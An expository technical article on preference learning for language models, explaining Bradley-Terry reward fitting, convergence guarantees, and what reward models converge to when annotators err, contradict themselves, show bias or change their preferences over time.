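# Does preference learning settle on stable preferences when human preferences are wrong or changing?

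## How rewards are learned from comparisons, and three meanings of stability

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. Chatbot developers rely on it because nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scoring function, called the reward model, to many human judgements and then train the system to produce answers that score well. RLHF is now one part of what Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

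Annotators sometimes choose wrongly, answer the same question differently on another day, or change their preferences. The scores can still settle, and the values they settle on depend on the fitting method.

### From one choice to a trained system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why bread dough needs to rest. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A is a short paragraph, and answer B is a full page with a digression on the history of baking. An annotator working for the developer reads both and picks A. This is a pairwise comparison. The fitting step uses only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, not the annotator's reasons.

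Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the same process at scale for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came shortly before ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. This is quicker than judging pairs one at a time, since a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 comparisons. The dataset for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. The contractors were therefore largely judging answers to other people's questions, and the researchers acknowledge that a contractor could read a prompt differently from how its writer meant it.

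The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. To connect these numbers with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model. For two responses to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the arrangement to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Fitting then means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss, and training lowers the average:

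loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong.

Suppose annotators chose A over B in 75 of 100 comparisons. If d is the reward gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss is −0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.75, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.75. This happens at d = ln 3, or about 1.10, which is the log of the three-to-one odds. The minimum loss is still about 0.56 because no single value of d can fit all 100 choices, and the model treats the 25 votes for B as chance.

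Comparisons determine only the difference between two answers' rewards, so rewards of 1.10 and 0 fit these data exactly as well as rewards of 6.10 and 5. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two reward functions imply the same choices, and the same best behaviour for the trained system, if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. These differences also add up. If B beats a third answer, C, 75% of the time, then A's reward must be 2.20 higher than C's, and the model predicts that people will choose A over C 90% of the time, though real annotators may not.

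In the last stage, the system generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with weight β keeps the system near its starting point, where the reward model is most accurate. Rafailov and colleagues show that at the exact optimum of this trade-off, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). With β = 1, a reward gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds of A over B by 3. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 3 to the tenth power, which is 59,049. Training can therefore turn a preference that people expressed three times out of four into a near certainty, even if that preference is mistaken.

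Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model and trains the system on the comparisons in one stage. It replaces a response's reward with β times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption about how people choose.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a person's behaviour to infer the reward they were pursuing. It does not require people to compare pairs of answers, but it does require good demonstrations. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

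### Three kinds of stability

A claim that preference learning "settles on stable preferences" can concern the estimate, the answers or the target.

The estimate is stable when further comparisons stop moving the fitted reward gaps. Statisticians call this convergence, and it holds under conditions that they can state and prove. The answers are stable when a person who sees the same pair again picks the same response. The target is stable when the preference worth serving stays the same between the day the developer collects the data and the day the system acts on them. (Engineers also call a training run stable when the optimisation proceeds without breaking down. That is the sense in which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with better "training stability", and it has no bearing on the people who made the choices.)

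A developer can check the first kind without talking to the annotators again, by adding data and seeing whether the scores change. Checking the second requires asking annotators the same questions again. The third is harder to check because it requires a view about which preference counts, and the target can change even when a person's tastes don't. In the InstructGPT project, the training data prioritised helpfulness to the user, but for the final evaluations Ouyang and colleagues told the labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, because these were what the researchers really cared about.

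The first kind of stability can hold while the other two fail. For example, an annotator who is learning to program might compare answers that explain every step (A) with answers that give only code (B). In spring she picks A 90% of the time. By autumn she has learned enough to find the explanations tedious, and she picks A 30% of the time. Three quarters of her comparisons are from spring, so she picks A in 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% of all comparisons. A reward model that gives each style one score will score A 1.10 higher than B.

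That number settles as comparisons accumulate. If they come at random from this mixture, its standard error is about 0.12 with 400 comparisons and about 0.01 with 40,000. Her answers are much less steady. If the developer asks her an autumn question twice and she answers independently each time, she contradicts herself in 42% of cases (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Her preferences have also changed. A fit to the autumn data alone would give a gap of −0.85, in favour of bare code, yet a system trained on the pooled score will keep explaining every step. More data in the same proportions would make the developer more confident in a score that doesn't match her autumn preferences.

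### Error, inconsistency and drift

Three different faults can stand between an annotator's answers and the preference worth serving.

A preference error is a judgement that departs from what the person would choose if informed and attentive. A shopper makes one when she buys the more expensive of two sunscreens because she thinks it protects better, although both labels give the same protection factor and she would have bought the cheaper one had she read them. Annotators can make the same kind of error. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a finding by Hosking and others that people who judge language-model output tend to favour assertiveness over factuality, since facts are hard to check without outside help. Such an annotator can give the same answer every time, and all three kinds of stability might hold while the reward is still wrong.

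Inconsistency means that answers conflict, as when a diner chooses soup over salad on Monday and salad over soup on Tuesday, with the same menu and appetite. It also covers cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a cycle, because scores put the options in a single order. The way developers collect data can hide inconsistency. When a labeller ranks nine outputs, the 36 comparisons taken from that ranking cannot contradict each other, even if the labeller would have given conflicting answers when judging each pair separately.

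Preference drift is change over time in the preferences that generate the data. For example, someone who took two sugars in coffee at twenty might drink it black at forty. Drift can also happen within a working day. *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter in the online edition of Lambert's book, describes annotators whose preferences shift while they label many examples in a row, although the reward model treats each example as independent of the last.

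The three can look identical in a dataset. One annotator would always prefer A if she read carefully, but she guesses half the time, so she picks A in 75% of cases. A second reads everything, is torn, and picks A three times out of four. A third preferred A for the first three quarters of the project and has preferred B since. All three produce a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. Dates on the records would identify the third annotator. Repeating the questions would not distinguish the first two, since they contradict themselves equally often. The developer ought to treat them differently, though, because the first annotator's real preference for A is far stronger than 1.10.

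Published agreement rates leave the same ambiguity. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The remaining 27% must be some mixture of slips, wavering and differences of taste between people, but the agreement rate doesn't show how much each contributes.

### One fixed reward behind every answer

The standard method assumes that one fixed reward generated every answer and that whatever the reward does not explain is noise. Rafailov and colleagues make this assumption when they model preferences as the product of a reward function that researchers cannot observe. Kaufmann and colleagues say that the typical approach assumes "inherent, stable preferences", and they contrast this with psychological research suggesting that people often construct a preference while being asked about it.

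The random utility model makes this assumption precise. Each option c has a fixed utility u(c), but the person perceives u(c) + ε(c), where ε(c) is a random disturbance, and chooses the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right), the probability of choosing c is proportional to exp(u(c)). With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward as the utility. On this reading, the 25 votes for B in the earlier example were cast when B's disturbance exceeded A's by more than 1.10, although nobody was mistaken about the facts and nobody's preferences had changed.

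The idea came from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which relates the distance between two stimuli on a mental scale to the proportion of times an observer judges one above the other. The law originally applied to a single observer who compares stimuli in pairs and may not declare a tie. Thurstone's *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* describes the ideal conditions, in which one person judges every pair several hundred times, and lists lifted weights, grey papers and line lengths as the usual stimuli. It is reasonable to assume that a fixed quantity lies behind these judgements, since a weight, for example, is the same on every trial and the experimenter can weigh it. Thurstone regarded applying the law to opinions about nationalities as a "rather severe test" of it.

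Economists gave the same mathematics a different meaning. Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce for his discrete-choice models, an approach economists now call random utility maximization. In his account, the probabilities arise because people's tastes differ, so they switch at different points as the cost of an option changes. A 75% share for A can then mean that three quarters of a population firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, whereas for Thurstone it meant that a single observer wavered. RLHF uses the same formula without specifying which meaning applies, and a dataset pooled from 40 contractors probably contains both disagreement between people and wavering by individuals.

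Reinforcement learning gave another reason to treat the reward as fixed. Lambert traces the field to control problems in which a given action in a given situation always earns the same reward. He contrasts this with human preferences, which drift with experience.

Some early work relaxed the assumption about noise. Christiano and colleagues, who trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between short video clips, assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make occasional errors when one clip is far better than the other. With this allowance, the predicted probability of a choice never rises above 95%, and the same 75% of votes for A implies a reward gap of ln 3.5, about 1.25, instead of the plain model's 1.10. The allowance covers random slips, but not an annotator who errs in the same direction every time or whose preferences have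 changed.

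## When the estimate provably converges

The standard assumption is that one fixed reward underlies every answer and that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If that is true, the estimated differences in reward approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, and theorists have worked out how fast. The proofs start from a fixed reward and show only that the estimate converges.

### Why the fit settles on the right gap

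If the true probability of choosing A over B is 0.75, the expected loss is lowest when the fitted gap d is ln 3, or about 1.10, as in the earlier example of 75 votes out of 100. The expected loss has two parts. One is the entropy of the choices, which does not depend on d. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. A gap of ln 3 predicts 75% for A, so the divergence is zero. A gap of 0 predicts an even split and adds 0.13 to the loss, while a gap of 2.20 predicts 90% for A and adds 0.09. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use the same decomposition to show that the true reward minimises the expected loss over any collection of prompts and responses.

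The loss is also convex, because its curvature at d, σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), is always positive. A fitting procedure that keeps moving downhill therefore cannot get stuck at a wrong value. With many responses, the total loss is a sum of such curves, one for each compared pair, so it is convex in the whole set of reward gaps.

The developer does not know the true probability and has to use the observed share of votes for A. In 100 comparisons, that share has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 0.043. Shares of 71% and 79% are therefore quite likely, and they give fitted gaps of 0.90 and 1.32. In general, if p is the true probability and n the number of comparisons, the standard error of the fitted gap is about

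1 / √(n p (1 − p))

The error is 0.23 after 100 comparisons and 0.023 after 10,000. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so reducing it tenfold requires a hundred times as many.

### What each condition contributes

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If ten annotators each judge the pair ten times and repeat their first answer from memory, the dataset has 100 records but only ten independent answers, and the standard error is 0.73 instead of 0.23. Comparisons taken from the same ranking are also not independent. Zhu and colleagues prove that the fit still converges when developers split rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Their proof assumes that people rank according to the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry in which a person picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. In their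 error bound, n is the number of rankings, not pairs. Fitting each ranking as a whole gives a smaller error when there are many rankings, and in their simulations the advantage was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four.

The reward behind the answers must also stay the same. If it keeps changing, the estimate may never settle. For example, someone might pick A 90% of the time in one period and 30% in the next, and keep alternating, with each period twice as long as the last. Her overall share of votes for A would swing between about 70% and 50% forever, and the fitted gap would swing between 0.85 and 0. The score for the annotator who was learning to program settled only because her spring and autumn answers came in fixed proportions.

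The third condition is that the choice model is correct. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive Bradley-Terry from a random utility model in which the disturbance is each annotator's personal bias. If the difference between two such biases follows a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, this gives Thurstone's model. Both models can reproduce any share of votes on a single pair, but they give different predictions when pairs share options. Suppose people choose A over B 95% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. Bradley-Terry predicts that C will beat A about once in 360 comparisons, and Thurstone's model predicts about once in 2,000. If people follow Thurstone's model, no set of Bradley-Terry scores matches all three pairs, and the fitted scores converge to a compromise between them.

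Finally, the comparisons have to link the responses together. Draw a point for each response and, for each comparison, an arrow from the loser to the winner. The scores have a finite best fit, unique apart from an added constant, only if this graph is strongly connected, which means that one can follow the arrows from any response to any other. There are two ways to violate this condition:

- No comparison links two groups of responses. The developer could then raise every score in one group by any amount without changing the loss, so the data do not determine how the groups compare.
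- The arrows between two groups all point the same way. Raising the winners' scores then always lowers the loss, so the fitted gap grows without limit.

The second problem can arise by chance. If people choose A over B 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance that A wins all of the first 100 comparisons. The chance of 1,000 straight wins is only about 0.004%. More data on the same pair therefore fixes this problem, whereas more data within two separate groups will never link them. A cap on the size of the scores also stops them from growing without limit. Zhu and colleagues impose such a cap, so they need only a connected graph, whichever way the arrows point.

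Even when the graph is strongly connected, the data don't determine the overall level of the scores, because comparisons provide information only about differences. Researchers fix the level by convention, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero. The unit of reward is also a convention, because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the spread of the noise. If the same annotators became twice as noisy, the fitted gaps would halve even if their underlying preferences stayed the same. A gap of 1.10 therefore measures the strength of a preference relative to the noise in people's choices.

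### Choices that are nearly certain

The standard error of the estimated gap grows as p approaches 0 or 1, because p(1 − p) is in its denominator. If people choose A 99% of the time, 100 comparisons give a standard error of about 1.0, more than four times the figure for a 75% preference. One-sided choices therefore show which response people prefer but give a very imprecise estimate of the size of the gap.

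This matters when the developer uses two observed pairs to predict a third. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) prove that for any number M, there are probabilities near 0 or 1 at which a small change in the chance that i beats k moves the predicted chance that i beats j by more than M times as much. The result covers a broad class of models in which choice probabilities depend on score differences, including Bradley-Terry.

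In the paper's example, k beats j 2% of the time. Suppose one fitted model gives i a 99.99% chance of beating k and another gives it a 98.01% chance. The two models make almost identical predictions for the observed pairs but differ widely on the unobserved pair, i and j. By the paper's own formula, the first model gives i a 99.5% chance of beating j (the printed figure of 0.96 appears to be a slip), and the second gives it an even chance.

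Xu and Kankanhalli also trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on made-up preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. They varied how often the second beat the third and left out all comparisons between the first and the third. The trained model's preference on the missing pair jumped from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. Some jumps happened outside the regions that the theory identifies, and the researchers suspect that existing biases in the model and difficulties in optimisation caused them.

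All of this is consistent with convergence. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, fitting it to enough data on both observed pairs will get the third pair right. But that can take a very large number of comparisons. To distinguish 99.99% from 99.9%, for example, a developer has to count events that happen once in 10,000 comparisons.

### The theorem for a reward model with features

A chatbot can produce far more responses than annotators can compare, so a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. Zhu and colleagues analyse the simplest such model. They describe each prompt s and response a by d numerical features, φ(s, a), and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights θ*. In a language model, the features can come from the network's last hidden layer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical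 Perspective*, give d as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B.

If θ̂ denotes the fitted weights, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n)]

Here n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The number γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward gap the model allows, so it is small when the model allows near-certain choices.

The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gaps on the pairs that people compared. The theorem guarantees that this error falls in proportion to 1/√n. Σ is the average of x xᵀ over all comparisons in the dataset, where x is the difference between the two responses' features. The squared norm of an error v is vᵀΣv, which equals the average of (v · x)², and v · x is the error in the reward gap for one pair. An error on a rare kind of pair hardly affects the average, and an error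 on a kind of pair that is missing from the data may not affect it at all.

The bound is also loose at realistic sizes. InstructGPT's reward data had roughly 33,000 prompts. With that many rankings and 4,096 features, √(d/n) is about 0.35. If the model allows gaps of up to 5, dividing by γ makes this about 150 times larger. Actual errors may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

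### A converged estimate can still pick a bad response

A reward model is meant to select good responses, but convergence in this norm does not ensure that it will. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a four-response example. One feature lowers the true reward by 1, and another raises it by 0.1. The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons between the first two responses and one comparison between the second and the third.

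| Response | Harmful feature | Useful feature | True reward | Fitted reward after one unlucky answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| Second | yes | no | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| Third | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The first two responses differ only in the useful feature, so the many comparisons between them give an accurate estimate of its weight. The weight of the harmful feature depends on the single comparison between the second and third responses. The true gap between those two is −1, so the second response wins with probability σ(−1), about 27%. When it wins, the fit gives the harmful feature the largest positive weight the cap allows. The last column shows the resulting scores when n is large. A system that picks the highest-scoring response then chooses the first, whose true reward is one point lower than the fourth's.

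More comparisons between the first two responses don't help. The weight of the harmful feature is wrong by about 2.4, but only one comparison in n involves that feature, so this error contributes 2.4/√n to the norm, or 0.024 at n = 10,000. The error in this norm, which the theorem uses, goes to zero, but the system still fails in about 27% of possible datasets. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss of reward is at least 0.1, however large the dataset.

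Their remedy, pessimism, is to consider every set of weights within the theorem's error bound, not just the best-fitting one, and give each response the lowest score that any of them implies. With high probability, the true weights are among those considered. The first response's pessimistic score then cannot exceed its true reward of −0.9, so it loses to the third response, which scores 0. The fourth response's pessimistic score approaches 0.1 as comparisons accumulate, so with enough data the system chooses it. The expected shortfall now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the ordinary fit converged in the norm but selected badly, while the pessimistic version improved steadily.

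Pessimism works here even though nobody compared the fourth response with anything. The fourth response differs from the third only in the useful feature, which the comparisons between the first two measured. In general, the data need to cover the features of the best response but not those of every bad one. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, show that some coverage is necessary. If the feature difference between two candidate responses is not a combination of the feature differences between responses that people have compared, two possible rewards fit the data equally well, and no algorithm can do well on both.

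Exact pessimism is impractical for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is a rough substitute, since it keeps the system near the kinds of responses the developer has data on. Both methods protect only against sampling error. If annotators consistently favour a bad feature, more data shrinks the error bound around the wrong weight, and the pessimistic system will choose the bad feature.

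### Neural reward models

Developers usually train the whole network, not just its last layer. The loss is then still convex in the reward gaps but not in the network's weights, so training can stop at a poor solution. Zhu and colleagues show that the true reward still minimises the expected loss if the network can represent it. However, their error bound for curved reward functions includes a term that does not vanish as n grows, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

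Sun and colleagues get around this by bounding the error in the network's predictions rather than in its weights. They note that comparisons are much sparser in reward modelling than on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is ample for estimating 130 separate scores. In reward modelling, N responses may have only N/2 comparisons between them, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The network can learn only because it scores responses from an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the prompt and response, and similar embeddings receive similar scores.

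Their theorem bounds the expected mismatch between true and predicted choice probabilities. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it falls in proportion to

n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d))

where β measures how smooth the true reward is and α is a second regularity constant. The error in the reward gaps then also goes to zero across most of the embedding space. The theorem assumes that training ends close to the best possible fit.

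The exponent depends heavily on d. With α = 1, β = 2 and a ten-dimensional embedding, it is −4/14, so halving the mismatch takes about 11 times as much data. With 4,096 dimensions, it is −4/4,100, and halving the mismatch takes 2^1,025 times as much. These are worst cases. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually occupy a much smaller region than the number of dimensions suggests, and a rate based on that smaller dimension could be far better. The theorem establishes that neural reward models converge in principle, but it gives no realistic estimate of how many comparisons they need.

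The bound on the gap error also contains a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 5 for a 75% preference and about 100 for a 99% preference. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should compare responses whose rewards are fairly close.

### When only the ranking has to be right

A developer may not need exact reward gaps. If a system generates ten responses and returns the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a weaker goal, order consistency, in which a response with a higher true reward than another should also have a higher learned reward. This holds when the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true one.

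The weaker goal needs weaker assumptions about people. Sun and colleagues assume only that annotators pick the better response at least half the time, and that they become more reliable as the gap in quality between the responses grows. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy both assumptions, so the developer doesn't have to know which model is correct. If people pick the better response in a pair more than half the time, the prediction that best matches their answers ranks that pair correctly.

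The order also becomes clear much sooner than the size of the gap. For the pair with a 75% preference, the chance that A fails to win a majority is about 8% after ten comparisons and less than one in ten million after 100, while the standard error of the gap falls only by a factor of about three. Chen and Tan prove a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Their algorithm estimates the gap for each compared pair, then infers the gaps for other pairs by combining these estimates with weights that keep the variance low. The expected loss from choosing a wrong response shrinks like exp(−c n/H), where c is a constant and H measures the problem's difficulty, which is high when the best response is only slightly better than its rivals. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on n/H, apart from the constant. Near-ties still need many comparisons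 to order correctly. For a 51% preference, the chance of getting the order wrong is still about 2% after 10,000 comparisons.

Sun and colleagues' formal guarantee for order consistency is harder to apply. It starts from a model that already agrees with nearly all the annotations, and its conditions allow at most 15% disagreement. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they judged independently, even a perfect predictor could match only about 84% of their answers, leaving about 16% disagreement, which is above the limit. The simpler argument about majorities avoids this problem but requires the majority to be right. Where most annotators prefer an assertive falsehood to a hesitant truth, more data will make the wrong order more certain.

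Standard RLHF also depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as the order of the rewards, because a larger gap makes training favour the higher-reward response more strongly. In the earlier example with a penalty weight of 0.1, doubling every reward would preserve the order but raise the factor on A's odds from 59,049 to about 3.5 billion.

Gap sizes matter again when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. The right choice depends on how much worse the catastrophe is, which a ranking of the three outcomes doesn't show. The paper's method estimates this from response times, since fast answers often indicate strong preferences. It compares response times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers. In tests on synthetic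 data with simulated response times, it needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to reach the same accuracy.

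## What the reward model converges to when the answers are faulty

When the assumptions behind the convergence proofs fail, the scores usually still converge, but to different values. White (1982) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* that, for statistical models in general, a maximum-likelihood estimate from a wrong model still approaches a definite value as data accumulate, under regularity conditions, but that value may not be the quantity the researcher set out to measure.

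Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what this value is for reward models. Apart from constants, the expected loss is

Σ w(A, B) · KL( P(A preferred to B) ‖ σ(r(A) − r(B)) )

The sum runs over all pairs, w(A, B) is the share of comparisons between A and B, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in the convergence proof. The scores that minimise this sum are the best-fitting wrong reward. When no scores can match every pair, the pairs that people compared most often influence the minimising scores most.

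At the minimum, the slope with respect to every score is zero. This gives one condition for each response A, summed over the responses B that it met:

Σ w(A, B) · σ(r(A) − r(B)) = Σ w(A, B) · P(A preferred to B)

The model predicts exactly as many wins for each response as that response actually gets. So if people compare all pairs equally often, the response with the most wins gets the highest score.

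The developer can sometimes see that the model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities only if the odds of A over B equal h(A)/h(B) for some positive function h. The odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must then equal the odds of A over C, and the developer can easily check this with data on all three pairs. But faulty answers can also pass this check. The model then reproduces the faulty probabilities exactly, so the developer can't detect the problem from how well the model fits.

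### Random flips

Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time, but annotators click the wrong button in 20% of comparisons. A's recorded share is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, so the fitted reward gap converges to ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, instead of 1.10. In general, a flip rate of ε turns a share p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p. If ε is below one half, the reward model still ranks the two responses in the right order, but with too small a gap between them.

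Flipped answers shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. When 20% of answers are flipped, no recorded share can exceed 80%, so the reward gap for a 99% preference shrinks from 4.60 to 1.35. The true gap is about four times that of the 75% preference, but the learned gap is only about twice as large.

Because of this uneven shrinkage, the flipped answers no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model once there are three responses. If the true shares are 75% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 90% for A over C, the recorded shares are 65%, 65% and 74%. Under the model, the first two recorded shares imply 78% for A over C, so no set of rewards matches all three. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the gap between A and B settles at 0.56, instead of the 0.62 it would reach if only A and B were compared. The limit for one pair depends on which other pairs are in the dataset.

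The flipped answers may have a modest effect on the trained system. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 488 instead of 59,049, which still makes A nearly certain if the two started out equally likely. A developer who knows the flip rate can also recover the original share by calculating (0.65 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.75. Corrected training losses use this idea.

Flips do more damage when their rate differs between pairs. Suppose three responses have rewards A = 3.5, B = 3 and C = 0. People should choose A over B 62% of the time, A over C 97% and B over C 95%. But if A and C look alike on the screen, annotators might flip 40% of the comparisons between them and none of the others. A's win rate against C then drops to 59%. If people compare all pairs equally often, A's win rates add up to 1.22 and B's to 1.33, so the model scores B above A, even though A wins 62%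 of their direct comparisons and those contain no errors.

### Errors that always point the same way

Rushed annotators might take length as a sign of quality. Suppose answer A's true reward is 0.5 higher than answer B's, but B is a page longer and each extra page adds 1.0 to an answer's apparent reward. The annotators then choose as if A's reward were 0.5 lower than B's, and A wins only 38% of the time.

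These choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly if a length bonus is added to the reward, so the fitted reward converges to this biased version. With ten comparisons, A has a 13% chance of winning a majority by luck. With 100 comparisons, the chance is about 0.4%, and with 10,000, A's fitted reward is about 24 standard errors below the other answer's.

White also proposed tests for a wrong model, but they detect departures from the assumed distribution, and here there are none. The data would be identical if the annotators really did value the extra page. Comparing only answers of equal length avoids the bias, but then the developer can't learn how much length is worth. To tell a real preference from an error, the developer needs evidence from outside the comparisons, such as the choices people make after checking the facts.

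### Cycles

Suppose people choose response A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. Three annotators who rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B produce these shares, even though each of them is consistent. One person can also produce them by judging on accuracy, brevity or tone, depending on the day, if the three criteria rank the responses in those orders. Measuring how often individual people give cyclic answers requires experiments that repeat questions.

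The odds around the cycle multiply to 8, but Bradley-Terry scores can only produce odds that multiply to 1. Each response wins 2/3 of the time against one rival and 1/3 against the other, so if people compare all pairs equally often, all three win equally often and get the same score. The model then predicts an even split on every pair. A system trained on these scores keeps whatever leaning among the three it started with.

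Sampling the pairs unequally produces a ranking. If 60% of the comparisons are between A and B and each of the other pairs gets 20%, the scores settle at about 0.19 for A, 0 for C and −0.19 for B. Giving the 60% share to B and C instead puts B first, and giving it to C and A puts C first. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits both remaining pairs perfectly and predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, when C actually wins 67% of the time.

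Rankings can depend on sampling even without cycles. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves this for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that favours responses by their probability of beating a sampled alternative. For any number of responses above two, preferences can have a clear order from best to worst and the choice of sampling can still put the best response in any position except last. Sampling does not affect the ranking if preferences meet a stronger condition: whenever A ranks above B and B above C, people choose A over C at least as often as they choose either A over B or B over C. Preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model meet this condition.

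Developers often use the latest version of a system to generate the responses for the next round of comparisons. If preferences are cyclic, this can keep both the system and the reward model's estimate from settling. When the system mostly produces A, most new comparisons are against A, and C does well in them. Once C dominates, B does well, and then A again. Chen and colleagues prove that these oscillations can persist when each update is large and most of the sampled responses come from the current system. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence.

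### Nash-style methods

Some researchers have dropped the single score. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a preference model that takes two responses and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. This model can represent a cycle because it doesn't have to place the responses on one scale. In training, two copies of the system play a game where each copy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither copy can gain by changing only its own.

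For the cycle above, the equilibrium is to give each of A, B and C a third of the time. This strategy wins half of its comparisons against any opponent, whereas a system that always gives A would lose two thirds of its comparisons to one that always gives C. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium is to give that response every time.

Flipping preference labels at random, at the same rate for every comparison, doesn't move the equilibrium, because it shrinks every payoff towards one half by the same factor. But the equilibrium shifts when the labels share a bias, since the preference model learns the biased probabilities just as a reward model would.

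Without the score, a developer can no longer rank ten answers by a single number or measure how much better one is than another, and the system may, by design, give users different answers to the same question. Training is also harder. Wang and colleagues explain that with mirror descent, the standard algorithm for such games, successive versions of the system circle the equilibrium, and only their average converges to it. The developer would have to store the old versions and use them together. Adding a penalty for moving away from a reference system makes the final version converge, but to the equilibrium of a different game. Their method solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. In theory, this leads a single system to the original equilibrium.

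The equilibrium also need not satisfy people on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this shortfall with a ratio called distortion. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, for the worst possible population. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number k sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. For large k, the Nash method's distortion is about k/2, while RLHF's is at least about k. With the usual limit on how far the system may move from its starting point, the Nash method's distortion is still about k/2, but RLHF's can grow exponentially with k.

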